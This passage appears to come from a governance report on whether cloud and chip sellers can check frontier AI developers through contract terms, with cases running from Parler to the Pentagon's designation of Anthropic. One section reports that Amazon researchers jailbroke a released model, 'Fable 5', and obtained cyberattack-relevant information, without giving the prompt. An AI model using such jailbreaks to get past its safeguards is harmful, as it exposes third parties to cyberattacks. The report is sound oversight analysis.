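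Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the model posed no huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. The breach still matters for gatekeeping because Microsoft, which skipped the review, was a member of the board, was the only compute seller and had a product to launch. When those roles conflicted, at least some people at Microsoft put the launch first.

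OpenAI may also have tried to avoid a review. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Harrison Dupré describes it as an internal board that reviewed models before release, so it was probably the same body. Toner made a broader complaint in 2024, saying Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes on several occasions. OpenAI replied that it was disappointed she kept returning to these issues and pointed to an independent review of the directors' decision to fire Altman (Fortune, 2024).

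It is unclear whether Microsoft and OpenAI still use the board to review models, have replaced it with separate reviews or have let it lapse. They did not mention it in the terms they announced in January 2025, October 2025 or April 2026. The board's design did not require Microsoft to be OpenAI's only cloud provider. Microsoft still distributes OpenAI's models and has its own reasons to check them, so the board could have continued after the exclusive contract ended.

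### Whether a check was lost

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has reported, in announcements about their partnership, that Microsoft withheld compute from OpenAI over safety. Microsoft's 2023 account of how it handled increasingly capable models does not describe such a case either. Executives may still have discussed safety concerns in private. A developer with only one seller has reason to take that seller's concerns seriously before they lead to a refusal, and outsiders would not see those conversations.

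The best argument that OpenAI's move to several clouds removed a real check is that Microsoft lost private influence. While Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, it could have asked for tests, delays or information, and OpenAI would have found it hard to leave. The joint board also dates from those years, and OpenAI may have accepted outside reviewers partly because it needed Microsoft's compute and money. By 2026, if Microsoft objected to a training run, OpenAI might have been able to run it on another cloud.

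Microsoft never visibly used this power, but that is also only weak evidence that it never would have. The models OpenAI trained on Azure in those years were much less capable than today's, and few people thought that training GPT-4 was dangerous enough to justify cutting OpenAI off. Nobody needed the power in 2022, but it could have become important as the models improved.

Other evidence suggests that there was little to lose. Microsoft did obtain one veto in 2019, and it worked against a safety commitment. OpenAI's charter had a "merge and assist" clause, under which it would stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely and help that rival instead. Tech Brew reports that Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, made the clause his top safety demand in the negotiations, but found as the deal closed that Microsoft could block any such merger. The account relies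 on Amodei's notes and recollections. According to Farrow and Marantz, Altman denied that the veto provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

Microsoft may also have known less about OpenAI's internal safety debates than its position suggests. In November 2023 it was OpenAI's only cloud provider, a major investor and a partner in the safety board. When OpenAI's directors fired Altman that month, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella called Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. According to a magazine account reproduced on Readwise, they and other executives asked one another whether a dispute over speed and safety had caused the firing. A seller with so little insight into its customer would have had trouble judging a training run that the customer considered safe.

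Refusing would also have cost Microsoft a great deal. Exclusivity kept q near 1, but the investment that came with it raised m, the profit a seller loses by refusing. By 2023 Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI and was building OpenAI's models into its products. Blocking OpenAI's next major model would have hurt those products, Microsoft's cloud revenue and its investment.

Refusing to host a run now costs Microsoft less than it used to, partly because a refusal is less likely to stop the run. If Microsoft declined a run today and Oracle hosted it, Microsoft would lose the profit on that order and perhaps some later ones. But it would keep its stake in OpenAI, about 27% after the October 2025 restructuring, and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Ars Technica puts that share at 20%, up to an undisclosed cap and through 2030.

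It is also hard to tell whether competition caused any change in Microsoft's behaviour. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI replaced most of its board and became a for-profit company, while Microsoft began working with Anthropic and gained the right to pursue AGI on its own. Any of these changes could have affected how the two companies handled safety, even if Microsoft had remained the only seller. A comparison would need another developer that stayed with one cloud over the same years, and neither of OpenAI's closest rivals fits, because Google trains on its own chips and Anthropic uses several clouds.

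Under the announced terms, Microsoft had the legal power in 2023 to keep OpenAI from training on other clouds, but it had lost that power by the end of 2025. The change removed a safety check only if Microsoft would have used that power as the models became more dangerous. Its conduct in the exclusive years gives little reason to think it would have. It joined a review board that had no announced authority over training, tested a product in India without that board's review, and gave up control over where OpenAI trained before it gave up control over sales.

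## What compute contracts let a seller demand or stop

Microsoft's exclusive contract let it keep OpenAI off other clouds. A seller's power to stop a training run on its own machines depends on more ordinary terms, which set what the customer may not do, when the seller may suspend service, and how either side can end the deal. Sellers publish their standard terms, but frontier developers usually negotiate their own. Most of those negotiated contracts are secret, though filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reveal parts of several.

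### The standard terms

The acceptable use policies of AWS, Google Cloud and CoreWeave contain nothing about training a dangerous AI model. They deal mainly with crime, spam, hacking and abusive content, so a seller that wanted to stop a dangerous training run under its policy would have to fit it into one of those categories. The table gives the closest fit in each of these policies and in Oracle's.

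| Seller | Closest ban | When the seller may act |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Encouraging violence, terrorism or other serious harm | At once for a security risk or possible liability; for any reason on 30 days' notice |
| Google Cloud | Distributing viruses or other destructive items | After a breach of the policy |
| Oracle | Injury to people or property | After a breach, for example by disabling access to material |
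| CoreWeave | Content that creates a risk to public safety or health | After a breach, which CoreWeave judges in good faith |

CoreWeave has the most room to interpret its own rules. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) states that its list of bans is not exhaustive, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen might well count as a risk to public health. The AWS (2021) policy is narrower. It bans customers from threatening, inciting, promoting or actively encouraging serious harm, and a developer that trains a dangerous model by accident does none of these. Google Cloud's ban on distributing destructive items would fit releasing a model better than training one. Google's ban on assisting the unlawful use of weapons applies only to its Maps platform.

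The policies work better once a model has done some damage. If a model broke into another company's network during training, its developer would probably have violated the AWS and CoreWeave rules on computer security, regardless of the developer's intent.

Under its customer agreement (AWS, 2026), AWS can suspend a customer immediately, without finding a breach, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to any third party or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. It can also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. A customer on these terms could do little about a refusal on safety grounds, because the agreement excludes liability for lost profits and unavailable services and caps most other claims at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

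CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) give it similar freedom over chips reserved in advance. After a material violation, CoreWeave can suspend the customer immediately and cancel the order from the end of that month. It then refunds what remains of the price after charging its higher on-demand rates for the time already used.

Sellers don't have to use these powers. CoreWeave reserves the right to investigate suspected violations but accepts no duty to do so. AWS promises not to look at a customer's content except to provide the service or comply with the law, so it would probably learn about a dangerous run from the press, a whistleblower or the developer itself.

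The missing safety clauses are poor evidence about competition. AWS and CoreWeave last revised their policies in 2021, two years before Egan and Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme for compute, and there is no sign that either company considered a safety clause and dropped it for fear of losing customers. Either could add one by posting a new version on its website. Negotiations with a frontier developer would be a harder test of whether a seller can keep such a clause.

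### What CoreWeave agreed with OpenAI

In May 2025, OpenAI negotiated most of CoreWeave's standard powers away. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which covers the rental of bare servers, allows CoreWeave to suspend service only in these cases:

- A court or law-enforcement order expressly requires it.
- A regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand.
- The two companies have agreed on an outage, for example for maintenance.
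- An event outside CoreWeave's control, such as a war or a power failure, interrupts the service.
- OpenAI fails to pay a bill it does not dispute.
- OpenAI asks for the suspension.

Even when a court orders a suspension, CoreWeave must help OpenAI challenge the order if OpenAI wants to, and must restore service as quickly as it can.

CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI requires OpenAI to follow an acceptable use policy. If OpenAI breaks the policy or uses the chips unlawfully, CoreWeave's only remedy is to have OpenAI cover claims that third parties bring, and CoreWeave "shall not have the right to terminate" over such use. On that wording, CoreWeave would have to keep the chips running until a court or regulator stepped in, even if it believed that OpenAI was breaking the law.

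The promise to cover claims also weakens CoreWeave's incentive to refuse. In the earlier model, the gains from refusing (d) included avoided liability, which shrinks if OpenAI pays when a victim sues. The protection is incomplete, because a developer whose model caused a disaster might be unable to pay.

The contract also limits what CoreWeave can learn and pass on. CoreWeave may record how heavily OpenAI uses the chips, which is enough to estimate the size of a training run. It may not look at OpenAI's data unless the law requires it, and it may not keep statistics that would reveal that data. CoreWeave would probably breach its duty of confidentiality if it volunteered information about a suspicious usage pattern to a regulator or another seller, and the contract does not cap damages for such a breach. The verifier role that Heim and colleagues describe would therefore need a law that compels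 the seller to report.

CoreWeave can still end the contract over other material breaches that OpenAI fails to fix, but it must then keep serving OpenAI for a transition period, whose length the companies have redacted. CoreWeave could also switch off the chips and accept the legal consequences, but a court might treat this as wilful misconduct, which also removes the cap on damages.

The published copy of the contract lists the acceptable use policy as an exhibit but does not reproduce it, so OpenAI's version may differ from the one on CoreWeave's website. The companies also redacted parts of the termination and liability clauses.

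CoreWeave kept much more power in its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta. It can limit Meta's use at its sole discretion for emergency maintenance, to protect the security of its own or its suppliers' systems, or to obey a government demand. Any use that violates the acceptable use policy is a breach of contract. If the breach is material and Meta doesn't fix it in time, CoreWeave can end the deal. Meta would then still owe all the remaining fees, minus whatever CoreWeave earns by selling the servers or renting them to someone else.

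This last term could make a refusal cost CoreWeave almost nothing, because the customer would cover most of m, the profit lost by refusing. But CoreWeave would first have to show that the training run broke the policy, which has no rule on dangerous models. The Meta contract refers to the policy on CoreWeave's website, so CoreWeave could add such a rule there and argue that it binds Meta, though Meta would presumably object. Doing the same with OpenAI would be much harder, because its contract refers to a fixed version attached to the agreement.

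The two contracts show that a developer can get a seller to give up its power to stop the developer, but that not every large customer does. Meta is a far bigger company than OpenAI, so size alone does not explain the difference. OpenAI may have been less willing to risk a sudden suspension because it rented most of its compute, while Meta had its own chips to fall back on. A neocloud that needs long contracts to finance its data centres also has reason to make this concession. Neither contract shows whether OpenAI threatened to take its business to another seller.

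### Anthropic's commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic outlined its largest compute contracts in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 and amended on 10 November. The table combines figures from Mint, Infobae and thezvi, who quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report on the prospectus.

| Seller | Anthropic's commitment | How the contract can end early |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion to April 2036 | Anthropic can cancel if Amazon commits a material breach |
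| Google | $111 billion | Mostly only after a serious breach that nobody corrects |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Mostly only after a serious breach that nobody corrects |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice after January or March 2027 |

The first three are largely take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays for agreed capacity even if it doesn't use it. Mint reports that if Anthropic spends less than $110 billion with AWS by April 2036, it must pay the difference.

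Take-or-pay terms mainly restrict the buyer, and they make switching sellers expensive. Suppose Anthropic moved work to another seller and finished $20 billion below its minimum spend with AWS. It would have to pay AWS $20 billion for compute it didn't use, on top of the other seller's bill. AWS could therefore demand a costly safety audit with little risk of losing Anthropic, provided the contract let it add such a condition after signing. It would have been easiest to include the condition before signing, but AWS had the least power over Anthropic then, because Anthropic could still have taken the order elsewhere.

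Refusing service could cost AWS a great deal or fairly little, depending on the contract's terms. If AWS withheld chips without a contractual right to, it would probably be in material breach. Anthropic could then cancel, and AWS would lose whatever remained of the $110 billion. If the contract treated a failed safety test as a breach by Anthropic, AWS might be able to stop service and still claim the money, as CoreWeave could with Meta. None of the reported terms mentions a safety test.

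It is also unclear whether AWS kept its standard right to end the contract on 30 days' notice. Amazon built its Rainier campus for Anthropic, and a developer that had promised to pay for ten years would be unlikely to accept that term. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave shows that a seller's published terms can be a poor guide to what its largest customers sign.

According to Mint, Amazon has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in financing, in instalments of $5 billion that depend on Anthropic reaching set levels of computing capacity. As reported, this condition gives Anthropic a reason to use more compute but does not concern what it trains. Amazon could have tied an instalment to an outside safety audit in the same way.

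### SpaceX's right to leave

Once the initial periods end, SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic let either company leave by giving notice, without needing a reason. The reported terms of the other three agreements do not give the seller this right. SpaceX could leave because it thought Anthropic's next model was too dangerous to host, and it would not have to prove this to a court. Anthropic could also leave if it disliked SpaceX's demands.

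SpaceX wanted the freedom to end its agreements with Anthropic. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes a 28 May post in which Musk wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's." Four days later, SpaceX's lawyers told the SEC that either side could use the exit "without adverse contractual consequences". They added that if the agreements ended, SpaceX could easily rent the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models.

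In terms of the model, SpaceX was claiming that m was low. It had a reason to say so, because it was explaining why it had not filed these agreements, and SEC rules can require a company to publish a contract on which its business substantially depends. Anthropic's monthly payments are due to more than double from the June figure, so SpaceX would now have to find new uses for much more compute if the agreements ended, although the shortage would help it.

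SpaceX gave up some freedom as the deal grew. The June terms would have let either side give notice after about three months, but the revised terms make both wait until early 2027. Cape Fear Advisors point out that the change kept the 90-day clause.

Ending the contract this way takes too long to stop many training runs. Suppose a seller learns on day 21 of a 90-day run that the developer's own tests suggest the model is dangerous, but no law forbids the run and no government intervenes. The table shows how soon the seller could stop the run without breaking its contract.

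| Terms | Earliest day the seller could stop the run |
|---|---|
| AWS standard terms, if the model counts as a security risk to others | Day 21 |
| AWS standard terms, by ordinary notice | Day 51 |
| CoreWeave standard terms, if it judges the model a risk to public safety | Day 21 |
| CoreWeave's contract with Meta, if the run is a material breach | After a notice period of undisclosed length |
| CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI | No right to stop it for this reason |
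| SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic, once notice is possible | Day 111, three weeks after the run ends |

A seller's right to end a contract can still influence a developer before the seller uses it. In April 2027, for example, SpaceX could threaten to give notice unless Anthropic lets an outside auditor test its next model. Anthropic would weigh the audit against having to replace several hundred megawatts of capacity within three months, and during a shortage it would probably accept the audit. SpaceX could use the same threat to get a higher price.

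### Musk's condition on harm to humanity

In May 2026, Musk also said that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, and that he had met Anthropic's staff before he was willing to go ahead.

Neither company has published a contract term that confirms this power. The passages that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from SpaceX's June prospectus, its letter to the SEC and Anthropic's October prospectus describe the 90-day exit without mentioning harm. The agreements could contain a separate clause that lets SpaceX act faster or during the initial periods. Musk may instead have been describing one use of the general right to leave, in which case SpaceX couldn't act before January 2027 without breaking the contract.

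The statement is still unusual. AWS and Google have sold compute for far longer, and neither has a published acceptable use policy that threatens to withdraw service because a customer's AI harmed humanity. SpaceX only began renting out compute on this scale in 2026, so its explicit safety condition is some evidence against the idea that each new seller is simply less careful than the old ones. Musk also presented his meetings with Anthropic's staff as a check on the customer before the sale, although a few meetings are a much weaker check than an independent test of a model.

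The condition has serious gaps as a safeguard. Musk spoke of harm by the AI, so the condition may not cover a model that is still in training and has not yet done anything. He did not define harm to humanity, which some people would limit to a catastrophe and others would extend to job losses or political bias. He also did not say what evidence SpaceX would need, who would judge it, or whether Anthropic could reply before it lost the chips.

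A vague condition might still make a developer careful, because the developer does not know for certain what the seller will tolerate. But it might be careful about the wrong things. If Anthropic believed that SpaceX would act on Musk's personal judgement, it would have reason to avoid annoying him, which might not make its models any safer.

Musk's other remarks, including his earlier one about ending the deal in a shortage, are about capacity. In November 2026, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts suggested that the SpaceX contract would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite to happen, Infobae reports. Neither company has reported a cancellation, but Musk has already given both a safety reason and a commercial reason for one.

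### When the seller is also a rival

SpaceX trains Grok, which competes with Anthropic's Claude models. If SpaceX cut Anthropic off, it could weaken a competitor. It could also use the same chips to train its own next model, as it said in its letter to the SEC. SpaceX might sincerely believe that Claude was dangerous and still profit from acting on that belief.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a similar conflict. Anthropic's prospectus describes all three as investors, competitors and customers as well as suppliers, according to Infobae. As competitors, they gain if Claude falls behind, so they may be too quick to find a safety problem, but they may also be too slow, because refusing to supply Anthropic would hurt their investments and their income from distributing its models. Mint reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through its relationships with the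 three companies' clouds, so their reasons to keep Anthropic running look stronger than their reasons to stop it.

The reported terms give SpaceX no comparable distribution business with Anthropic, so it has less commercial reason to set aside their rivalry. But if it cut Anthropic off, it would lose very large monthly payments until it found other customers or its own use for the chips.

Investing in Anthropic gives these sellers little formal control over what it trains. Amazon has no vote, board seat or observer at the company. Anthropic's Class N shares, held mostly by strategic business partners, carry no voting rights unless the law requires them, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A seller with a safety concern would have to raise it privately or use whatever power its compute contract gives it.

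Neoclouds such as CoreWeave avoid part of the problem. CoreWeave mainly rents out chips, so it has much less to gain from slowing OpenAI down, and outsiders would find a safety refusal from CoreWeave easier to believe than one from SpaceX. But CoreWeave signed away the right to refuse on safety grounds. SpaceX kept a right to end its contract without explanation, even though people would have most reason to doubt its motives.

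A contract could reduce the conflict by naming the safety tests a model must pass, letting an auditor that neither company controls decide whether it passed, and allowing the seller to suspend service only after a failed result. The developer would have some protection against a rival using safety as a pretext to cut off service, and the seller could act without having to defend its motives. Anthropic might accept such a clause more readily than one that gave Musk an undefined power.

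## Cases in which a seller refused, cut off or restricted a customer

Cloud companies have sometimes used their contractual powers against well-known customers. AWS cut off the social network Parler in January 2021, and Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025. Neither customer was using the services to train frontier AI. Several cases from 2026 come closer to frontier AI, but no seller in those cases appears to have withheld compute because it thought a model was too dangerous to train.

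| Case | What the seller or supplier did | Main reason | Frontier developer affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, 2021 | AWS ended its hosting | Violent content | None |
| Israeli intelligence unit, 2025 | Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services | Mass surveillance | None |
| Nvidia's cloud partners, 2026 | Nvidia reportedly limited whom they could serve | Apparently commercial, and US policy on China | Possibly some Chinese developers |
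| Pentagon designation, 2026 | Cloud companies stopped offering Claude for Pentagon work | Government order | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 warning, 2026 | Amazon reportedly told US officials about a security flaw | Cybersecurity | Anthropic |

### Amazon and Parler

Parler was popular with supporters of Donald Trump and reportedly had 15 million accounts, according to *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services* on Eric Goldman's blog. AWS told Parler several times that users' posts broke its acceptable use policy. Parler did not deny this, but said it was working on the problem.

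AWS cut off Parler within days of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Data Center Dynamics reported that the rioters had planned the attack partly on Parler, and it dates the cutoff to 10 January. PBS's *Amazon doesn't have to restore Parler web service, judge says* (2021) dates it to 11 January. AWS told Parler it clearly had no effective process for complying with the AWS terms. In court, Amazon called the suspension a "last resort" to keep Parler from harbouring violent plans.

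AWS could judge Parler with some confidence because all of Parler's users could read the posts. A training run leaves no comparable public record, so a compute seller would usually have to act on much less evidence.

The cut-off took Parler completely offline. *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reports that on 21 January the company still had only a bare-bones site, run through a Russian-owned service, so it was without its full service for at least ten days. Far more companies could host a social network than can host a frontier training run, yet Parler struggled to find a replacement. After the riot, any host that accepted Parler risked the same public anger as AWS. In terms of the earlier model, the sellers were not deciding independently, and having many of them did little to help Parler.

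A frontier developer would probably find a new seller more easily than Parler, because its contract could be worth enough to outweigh the bad publicity. Parler was a small customer by comparison, so AWS gave up relatively little by cutting it off.

The main visible consequence for Amazon was a lawsuit in which Parler alleged breach of contract and antitrust violations, and argued that Amazon had acted for political reasons to favour Twitter. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service. In her order, quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler’s request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*, she rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making AWS host such content. She did not dismiss Parler's underlying claims, so the ruling offers only modest reassurance to a seller that cuts off a customer under its standard terms.

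### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

On 6 August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Human Rights Watch (2025) names the customer as Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit. Microsoft's standard terms ban the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company announced a review on 15 August, and on 25 September it told Israel's defence ministry that it was disabling certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

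Microsoft reached this decision without reading the customer's data. Smith, Microsoft's president, says in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that staff instead examined the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages. They found evidence that the ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services, which supported parts of the *Guardian*'s report. Smith thanked the newspaper because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

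Microsoft opened this review only after journalists reported a specific violation. A seller worried about an AI training run would probably also depend on outsiders to identify violations.

The unit had probably moved the recordings out of the Netherlands before Microsoft acted. The *Guardian* reported, in a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the unit appeared to have done so within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the recordings to AWS. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment, and it is unclear whether the transfer to AWS took place.

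If the recordings did go to AWS, Microsoft stopped the unit from using Azure but did not stop the surveillance. The unit had several weeks' warning and apparently had another large seller available. A frontier developer could move a partly trained model just as quickly, but it would also need tens of thousands of available chips at the new provider. Those are much harder to find than storage space, so a cut-off in the middle of a training run would probably cause more delay.

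Microsoft has not disclosed how much revenue it lost. It kept its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity. Human Rights Watch and other groups asked it to suspend all business that contributed to abuses. Microsoft was also under pressure from its own staff, and The New Arab reports that a dozen employees had lost their jobs or been arrested after protests over the company's involvement in the war.

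This pressure raised d, the benefit a seller gets from refusing regardless of what its rivals do. Microsoft withdrew only some services, so m, the profit it lost, was probably small. The case suggests that a seller may refuse even when a competitor is willing to step in, if the pressure is strong and the lost business is modest. A seller would lose much more profit by refusing a frontier training contract, so it would be less willing to refuse one.

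### Nvidia and its cloud partners' customers

Nvidia makes most of the chips that neoclouds rent out, and in 2026 it reportedly tried to influence who could rent them. In July it announced the AI Compute Partnership, a programme for smaller cloud companies, which have to spend billions of dollars on chips and buildings before they have enough customers to reassure lenders. Nvidia promises to rent the chips itself if the company cannot find another customer. It had made $36 billion of these commitments by 26 July, typically for six years.

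In return, Nvidia receives half of any rental revenue above an agreed hourly rate, which is set to cover the cloud company's costs. If that rate were $2 and the chip rented for $3 an hour, Nvidia would earn 50 cents an hour in addition to the chip's sale price.

In August, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia had told some cloud companies to rent the chips only to customers Nvidia approved. The article, which Mint republished as *Nvidia pauses revenue-sharing deals with AI cloud companies*, also said that Nvidia preferred several smaller AI companies to a single large customer. Some cloud companies resisted, arguing that they should choose their own customers. According to the article, Nvidia then paused some of the revenue-sharing deals, and some of its employees worried that the programme could attract antitrust scrutiny.

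Nvidia denied the report, with a spokesperson saying the programme was "still in place" and continued to evolve because of high demand. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* points out that the *Journal* had described a pause in some deals rather than the end of the programme, so both accounts could be true.

Nvidia's reported reasons were commercial, not safety-related. It has to pay if a site stays empty, and it benefits if many young companies build on its chips. But a similar approval rule could make a safety refusal much harder to avoid. If Nvidia rejected a developer, every cloud company under the rule would have to do the same, however many there were. The developer would still have other options, such as a cloud company outside the programme or Google's and Amazon's own chips.

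Giving one supplier that much influence could also harm competition. Nvidia could favour developers that buy more of its chips or that it has invested in. It has invested in Anthropic, for example, so rejecting one of Anthropic's rivals would look suspicious even if Nvidia had a sound safety reason. The cloud companies' resistance also suggests that they would not readily give up choosing their own customers, at least unless a law required it or they received a large payment.

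Nvidia's preference for smaller customers would make it easier for a neocloud to turn one away, because a neocloud with 20 tenants depends less on each of them than a neocloud with a single large tenant does. But it can't host a frontier training run while those tenants are using its chips, so it would rarely have to make the most important gatekeeping decisions. Some sites in the programme could be large enough for a run. For example, Nvidia expects a Firmus campus in Batam, Indonesia, to grow to 360 megawatts and up to 170,000 chips.

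Nvidia has also reportedly limited how much its cloud partners can sell to Chinese companies. In November 2026, the *Financial Times* cited five people who said Nvidia had told cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). The rule applied to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff passed it on verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it.

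This restriction could directly affect AI training, because many Chinese developers train their models on compute they rent outside China. It followed US efforts to stop them from doing so. Whether a cloud company could accept a Chinese developer would depend on whether the company had reached its limit, not on how carefully the developer behaved. Still, if Nvidia applied the rule to all its cloud partners, a seller that obeyed it would have less reason to fear losing Chinese customers to a competitor.

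### The Pentagon and Anthropic's suppliers

Governments can also use suppliers to put pressure on a developer. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract but refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, a senior official told Axios that officials would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this" (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026).

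On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic" (CBS News, *Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Microsoft, which both supply the military, from renting chips to Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that the legal basis for such a broad ban was unclear.

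The formal order was narrower. It gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. According to a statement reproduced by KQ2, Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the designation allowed the company to keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon and to keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon also said they would keep Claude on their platforms for non-defence work.

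*Amazon transitions defense workloads, keeps Claude for others* (Lamba, 2026) reports that AWS helped customers move their Pentagon work from Claude to other models on its cloud. AWS could therefore obey the order and keep much of the revenue, while Anthropic lost the business.

These statements are mainly about selling Claude, not renting chips to Anthropic, although Microsoft's wording is broad enough to cover both. Anthropic went on to sign more compute contracts, including one in May to rent Colossus 1 from SpaceX. SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that signed AI agreements with the Pentagon on 1 May (SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026)). Serving Anthropic evidently did not stop these companies from being military suppliers.

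Competition protects a developer from one hostile seller, but not from a government that most sellers depend on. The sellers protected Anthropic by following the narrower order, which also suited them commercially. If Hegseth's original ban had been enforceable, though, having several suppliers would have helped Anthropic very little, because its largest ones all do business with the military.

The Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for limits the company had placed on its own model. If the government had been able to order every military supplier to stop serving Anthropic, it could have forced a cautious developer to drop its safeguards, using the same power that might stop a reckless one. This is a serious objection to giving compute sellers a larger gatekeeping role. Any law that asks sellers to withhold compute would need to say who can give the order, on what grounds, and how a developer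 can appeal.

Courts have reached different conclusions about the two designations, which the government made under separate laws. In August, a California court set one aside and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority saw the restrictions trained into Claude as manipulation of the product, and did not require Anthropic to have had a bad motive. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who wrote that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest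 and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

The appeals ruling could also make compute sellers more cautious about setting conditions on customers. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other US suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The case was about an AI model, and a court might treat cloud services differently. But a hyperscaler with large defence contracts could reasonably worry that reserving the right to suspend customers on safety grounds would make it look unreliable to the Pentagon.

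### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon appears to have come closer than any other seller to acting on a frontier developer's safety, when it found a problem with an Anthropic model. Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos models because of their hacking ability. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, a version with safeguards against misuse. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, and obtained information that could help with a cyberattack.

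Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the problem. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it on a call with White House officials that had been arranged for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking ability of all frontier models, including those of other developers.

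Other accounts differ on how much of this was Amazon's idea. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that Amazon called officials to share its report and that at least five other companies also called. Nolan's *A warning from Amazon* (2026) says it is unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model. Amazon has not confirmed the conversations.

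On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)).

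In the terms of the gatekeeping proposals, Amazon acted as a reporter rather than an enforcer. These accounts include no claim that it withheld chips or threatened to. Reporting the flaw probably did Amazon much less harm than cutting Anthropic off would have, because it did not breach their compute contract. Reporting was also more effective, because the government's order applied to the two models whichever cloud they ran on, whereas Anthropic could have replaced some of Amazon's chips by turning to Google or Microsoft.

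Amazon raised the problem even though it had invested in Anthropic, which is some evidence that a financial stake in a developer does not always keep a seller silent. But Amazon also develops its own models, and the other companies' calls suggest it was not alone in its concerns, which would have made speaking up easier.

Experts also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. She said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders of a computer system would normally ask. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same minor flaws. A compute seller acting alone on such a finding could easily have shut down a developer for weeks over a problem that other experts considered routine.

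Amazon's role as a compute seller may also have mattered less than it seems. Its researchers learned about the flaw by using a model Anthropic had already released, as any capable security company could have done, not by monitoring Anthropic's chips. To find a similar problem during training, Amazon would need Anthropic's permission to test an unfinished model, and Anthropic might be less willing to grant it after what happened in June.

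### Refusals that nobody sees

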